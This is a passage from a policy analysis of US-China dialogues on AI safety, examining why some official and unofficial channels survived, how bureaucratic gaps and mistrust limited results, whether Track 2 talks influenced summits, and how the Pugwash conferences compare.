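A neutral venue also does little to explain which channels survived. The 2024 government talks met in Geneva and stopped after one round, while the digital economy dialogue reached its eighth round in Beijing. The Track 1.5 dialogue involving the Asia Society also met in Beijing, in August 2026. Meeting in a third country makes it easier for individuals to attend, but it doesn't give their institutions a reason to continue the talks.

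### Shared interests and narrow subjects

A shared interest is not enough to keep a channel open. Brookings attributes the survival of its dialogue to mutual interest rather than trust, but the two countries had the same interest in the government talks that lapsed and in the military phone line that failed.

The way the two teams worked may have mattered more. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in a public discussion among participants that the teams published nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and private conversation (Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). The resulting friendships helped when the pandemic forced them to meet by video. Before the early rounds, each team also sent the other a memo on how military AI could fail. Meserole found these memos especially useful because a government that thinks its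 rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to take fewer precautions itself.

The teams also played war games based on accidents that either country could have caused, sometimes with Americans and Chinese on the same team. A participant in the 2024 Thailand meeting described a similar exercise to DefenseScoop, in which a faulty algorithm killed a pilot from the other country. The players realized that nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the weapon's owner could point to earlier safety testing. They then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

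These methods are sensible, but there is no good comparison group, because dialogues that used them and failed would probably have left little public record.

Narrow subjects seem to help governments more than they help unofficial dialogues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and left chip controls out of it. The presidents agreed on an incident channel four days later. In Geneva, by contrast, the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese wanted relief from export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

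Singer proposes that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks. They could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data. He thinks this is more realistic than in 2024 because the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

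The choice of subject matters as well as its breadth. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support from Chinese regulators, who concentrate on political content and information security. It expects more interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Kimmel found similar priorities in his small survey, where weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores for value and feasibility.

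The digital economy dialogue has lasted longer than most despite its broad agenda, so unofficial talks can survive without a narrow agenda. Narrowing the scope can also leave out AI, the subject that matters here. The science agreement survived partly because Washington excluded the category of technologies that includes AI.

### Information and continuity

Both governments can learn about their rival from unofficial talks, so both have a reason to tolerate them. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get them there faster.

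This may help explain why officials tolerate Track 2 talks more readily than joint research. A delegate can decide beforehand what to reveal, whereas a scientist who shares a laboratory for two years passes on skills that are hard to list or control. But the evidence for this is one anonymous participant's impression, and official talks provide information too.

Continuity of participants is a better-supported explanation. The Brookings and Tsinghua delegations stayed largely the same through two changes of American administration. Xiao said that the dialogue could also draw on nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States, so it did not depend on any one person being free to travel. The 2024 government talks had no similar pool of people. Their American leaders held posts in the Biden administration, and the Asia Society reports that one of those posts, at the State Department,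 no longer existed after the change of president.

The change of administration can't be the whole explanation, though, because Biden's officials stayed in office for eight months after the Geneva meeting and did not hold a second one. Continuity of membership is also partly a result of survival, since only a dialogue that lasts can have long-serving members.

The 2026 talks may have the same weakness, since nobody has announced a permanent office to run them.

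### A channel rather than a process

Support from the two presidents explains why government talks began in 2024 and resumed in 2026, but not why they produced so little. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the limited results partly to a gap between expertise and authority. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the people who decide what happens to those models.

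In this argument, governing advanced AI consists of five jobs: testing models, judging national security threats, weighing the effects on industry, negotiating with other countries, and getting a decision from top leaders. Neither government has one body that does all five or can reliably direct the bodies that do them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's largest group of model testers. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. Its standing is fragile, since the White House forced out a new director after four days in April 2026. The National Security Agency has more political weight but a narrower focus on intelligence and cyber operations. The Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but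 it has little AI expertise and Bessent has a small staff.

A June 2026 executive order began to connect some of these bodies. It encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of cyber abilities. But companies can refuse, and the order does not cover loss of control or most biological risks.

China's gap looks different because authority over AI and the ability to test it are split among several bodies. The Foreign Ministry negotiates abroad but cannot direct the ministries and security agencies that control AI at home. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, approves public AI services but concentrates on content and data. Several laboratories can test for dangerous abilities, but China's AI safety association connects them without doing any testing itself. One member, the Beijing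 Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which could make American officials reluctant to work with it.

Suppose the two presidents agreed that neither country would release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Bessent and the Chinese Foreign Ministry could draft the wording. Specialists would then have to agree on a test, companies would have to hand over unreleased models, and someone in each government would need the power to stop a release. If no office can do these things, the agreement creates what the Asia Society calls "a channel rather than a process." Diplomats can meet again, but nobody is responsible for carrying out what they decide.

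The Asia Society expects at least one to two years of work on a layered arrangement rather than a single treaty. The arrangement would combine technical contacts between expert bodies, political supervision, and small confidence-building measures on cyber and biological misuse. The Asia Society also hopes the talks will lead each government to give its experts more authority.

### Is mistrust the real limit?

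The Asia Society acknowledges that mistrust and competition are fundamental, and claims only that bureaucracy can prevent an agreement even when leaders want one. Other analysts consider politics the main constraint. Xiao also describes a gap between expertise and authority, but calls the main obstacles "less technical than political." She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

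The military phone line is good evidence for the political view. Both militaries had the equipment, the staff and the authority to use it. But when the US defense secretary called during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls on another hotline went unanswered after the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an aircraft collision in 2001. A better organized bureaucracy would not have helped if Beijing did not want to talk.

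Competition also limits what the governments are willing to discuss. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States could hold talks "because we are in the lead," and doubts that talks held on that basis will soon produce binding commitments. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump resisted new guardrails in September to preserve American leadership. Some Americans also want the talks to slow China down. MacCarthy and Schonander cite former official Chris McGuire, who wants safety agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Chinese officials who read such proposals could reasonably suspect that the United States is using safety as a pretext to contain China.

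*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank the R Street Institute, supports talking to China but opposes signing anything. It argues that AI has nothing negotiators can count and limit, as they once did with warship tonnage, and that Treasury officials should not set technical norms for AI safety.

Mistrust better explains why governments break off contact or leave a call unanswered, while bureaucracy better explains why an agreement that both presidents support, such as the one on the incident channel, still has no announced staff or procedures.

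The Asia Society's argument is weakest on Geneva. It attributes the failure there mainly to a lack of technical institutions on both sides, but Singer says the Americans did bring technical experts. A second round could also have exchanged information without an office to enforce an agreement. The incident channel will be a better test. If both governments name offices to run it and still don't use it in a crisis, mistrust will be a more likely cause than missing institutions.

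### Did Track 2 lead to Track 1?

Organizers have made two main claims of influence. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, the Woodside summit in November 2023 probably would not have produced results on AI. The participant argued that officials needed help with such a complicated subject before they felt comfortable recommending it to their presidents. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, said he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed one of the dialogue's principles, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

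The timing fits both claims. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began four years before Woodside, and the confidential company meetings in Geneva took place in the months just before it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that governments knew about those meetings. But officials had several reasons to put AI on the agenda. ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government that year, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before Woodside.

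Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, almost certainly overstated the glossaries' role in the nuclear statement when he said at the same event that progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary." Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossaries in August 2024, but the subject had reached the presidents at least nine months earlier. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) cites press reports from November 2023 that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command.

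The overlap in people shows that the dialogue had access to officials, but either could have influenced the other. The American delegates met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to meet them again afterward. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon when the Biden administration published its 2022 commitment to human control of nuclear decisions, so he may have brought an existing American policy into the dialogue rather than taken a new idea from it.

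The revival of government talks in 2026 has a strong rival explanation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that governments usually act on a new technology after a shock, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. On this view, Anthropic's Mythos model did more to revive the talks than years of discussion. Track 2 may still have supplied ideas that officials could use once they were alarmed.

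To prove that Track 2 influenced the Woodside summit, historians would need successive dated drafts of the agenda that show when AI was added and who proposed it. For the nuclear statement, they would need the negotiating drafts and notes from Track 2 briefings, ideally from both capitals. On current evidence, Track 2 probably made official talks easier to start, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

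### The Pugwash conferences

Supporters of AI dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety to Pugwash. The strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns defenses against nuclear missiles.

In the 1960s American scientists argued that missile defenses would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them to get through. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because its defenses would then have to stop only the enemy's surviving missiles. According to Pugwash (2025), American scientists convinced their Soviet colleagues, who convinced Soviet leaders. In 1972 the two governments signed the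 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites.

The first step is well supported. Matthew Evangelista, who wrote the main study of the subject, found that the head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further meetings with Americans. The second step is less certain because few records survive of what Soviet scientists told their leaders. American officials also made the argument directly, and Soviet leaders may already have concluded that the defenses would not work.

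According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly, but its informality and the secrecy of many records make its influence hard to assess. A literature review summarized by Open Philanthropy, a foundation, draws a more confident conclusion. It cites treaty negotiators who credited Pugwash, and reports that Mikhail Gorbachev called its scientists crucial to his views on nuclear weapons.

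The comparison with AI has limits. Governments owned the missiles, while private companies build most advanced AI. Satellites could count missile sites but cannot show how a laboratory trained a model. The argument over missile defense also took about eight years to get from those meetings to a treaty, and AI can change greatly in that time. Finally, Pugwash is famous because it may have succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often unofficial talks work.

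Chinese experts' access to power may be more comparable to that of Soviet scientists, who mattered because they could reach their leaders. The Asia Society reports that China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at the Tsinghua institute of Xue Lan and Fu Ying, but whether those experts can influence Xi is unknown.

### Which decisions the survivors changed

A channel can last for years without changing a government's decision. The table below covers the AI channels that survived with both countries taking part.

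| Channel | Decision it changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint university research | No government decision on AI safety on record | – |
| AI conferences | NeurIPS withdrew its wider sanctions rule | Strong: the reversal followed a Chinese boycott call by two days |
| Student exchange | No government decision on AI safety on record | – |
| Science agreement | No decision on AI safety on record | – |
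| Track 2 dialogues | Possibly the 2024 nuclear statement | Weak: timing and participants' claims |
| 2026 government talks | The governments agreed to create an incident channel | Strong for the agreement, none for its use |
| Shared scientific reports | None on record, although a Chinese state-linked think tank cited one | – |

The failed Geneva talks may have achieved more than most of the channels that survived. Sandia National Laboratories considers the nuclear statement the most significant result of the official discussions, and Concordia AI says in its newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* that the Geneva meeting produced it. The statement came six months after that meeting, but neither government has published a record connecting the two, and the presidents could have agreed on it through their ordinary preparations for the Lima summit.
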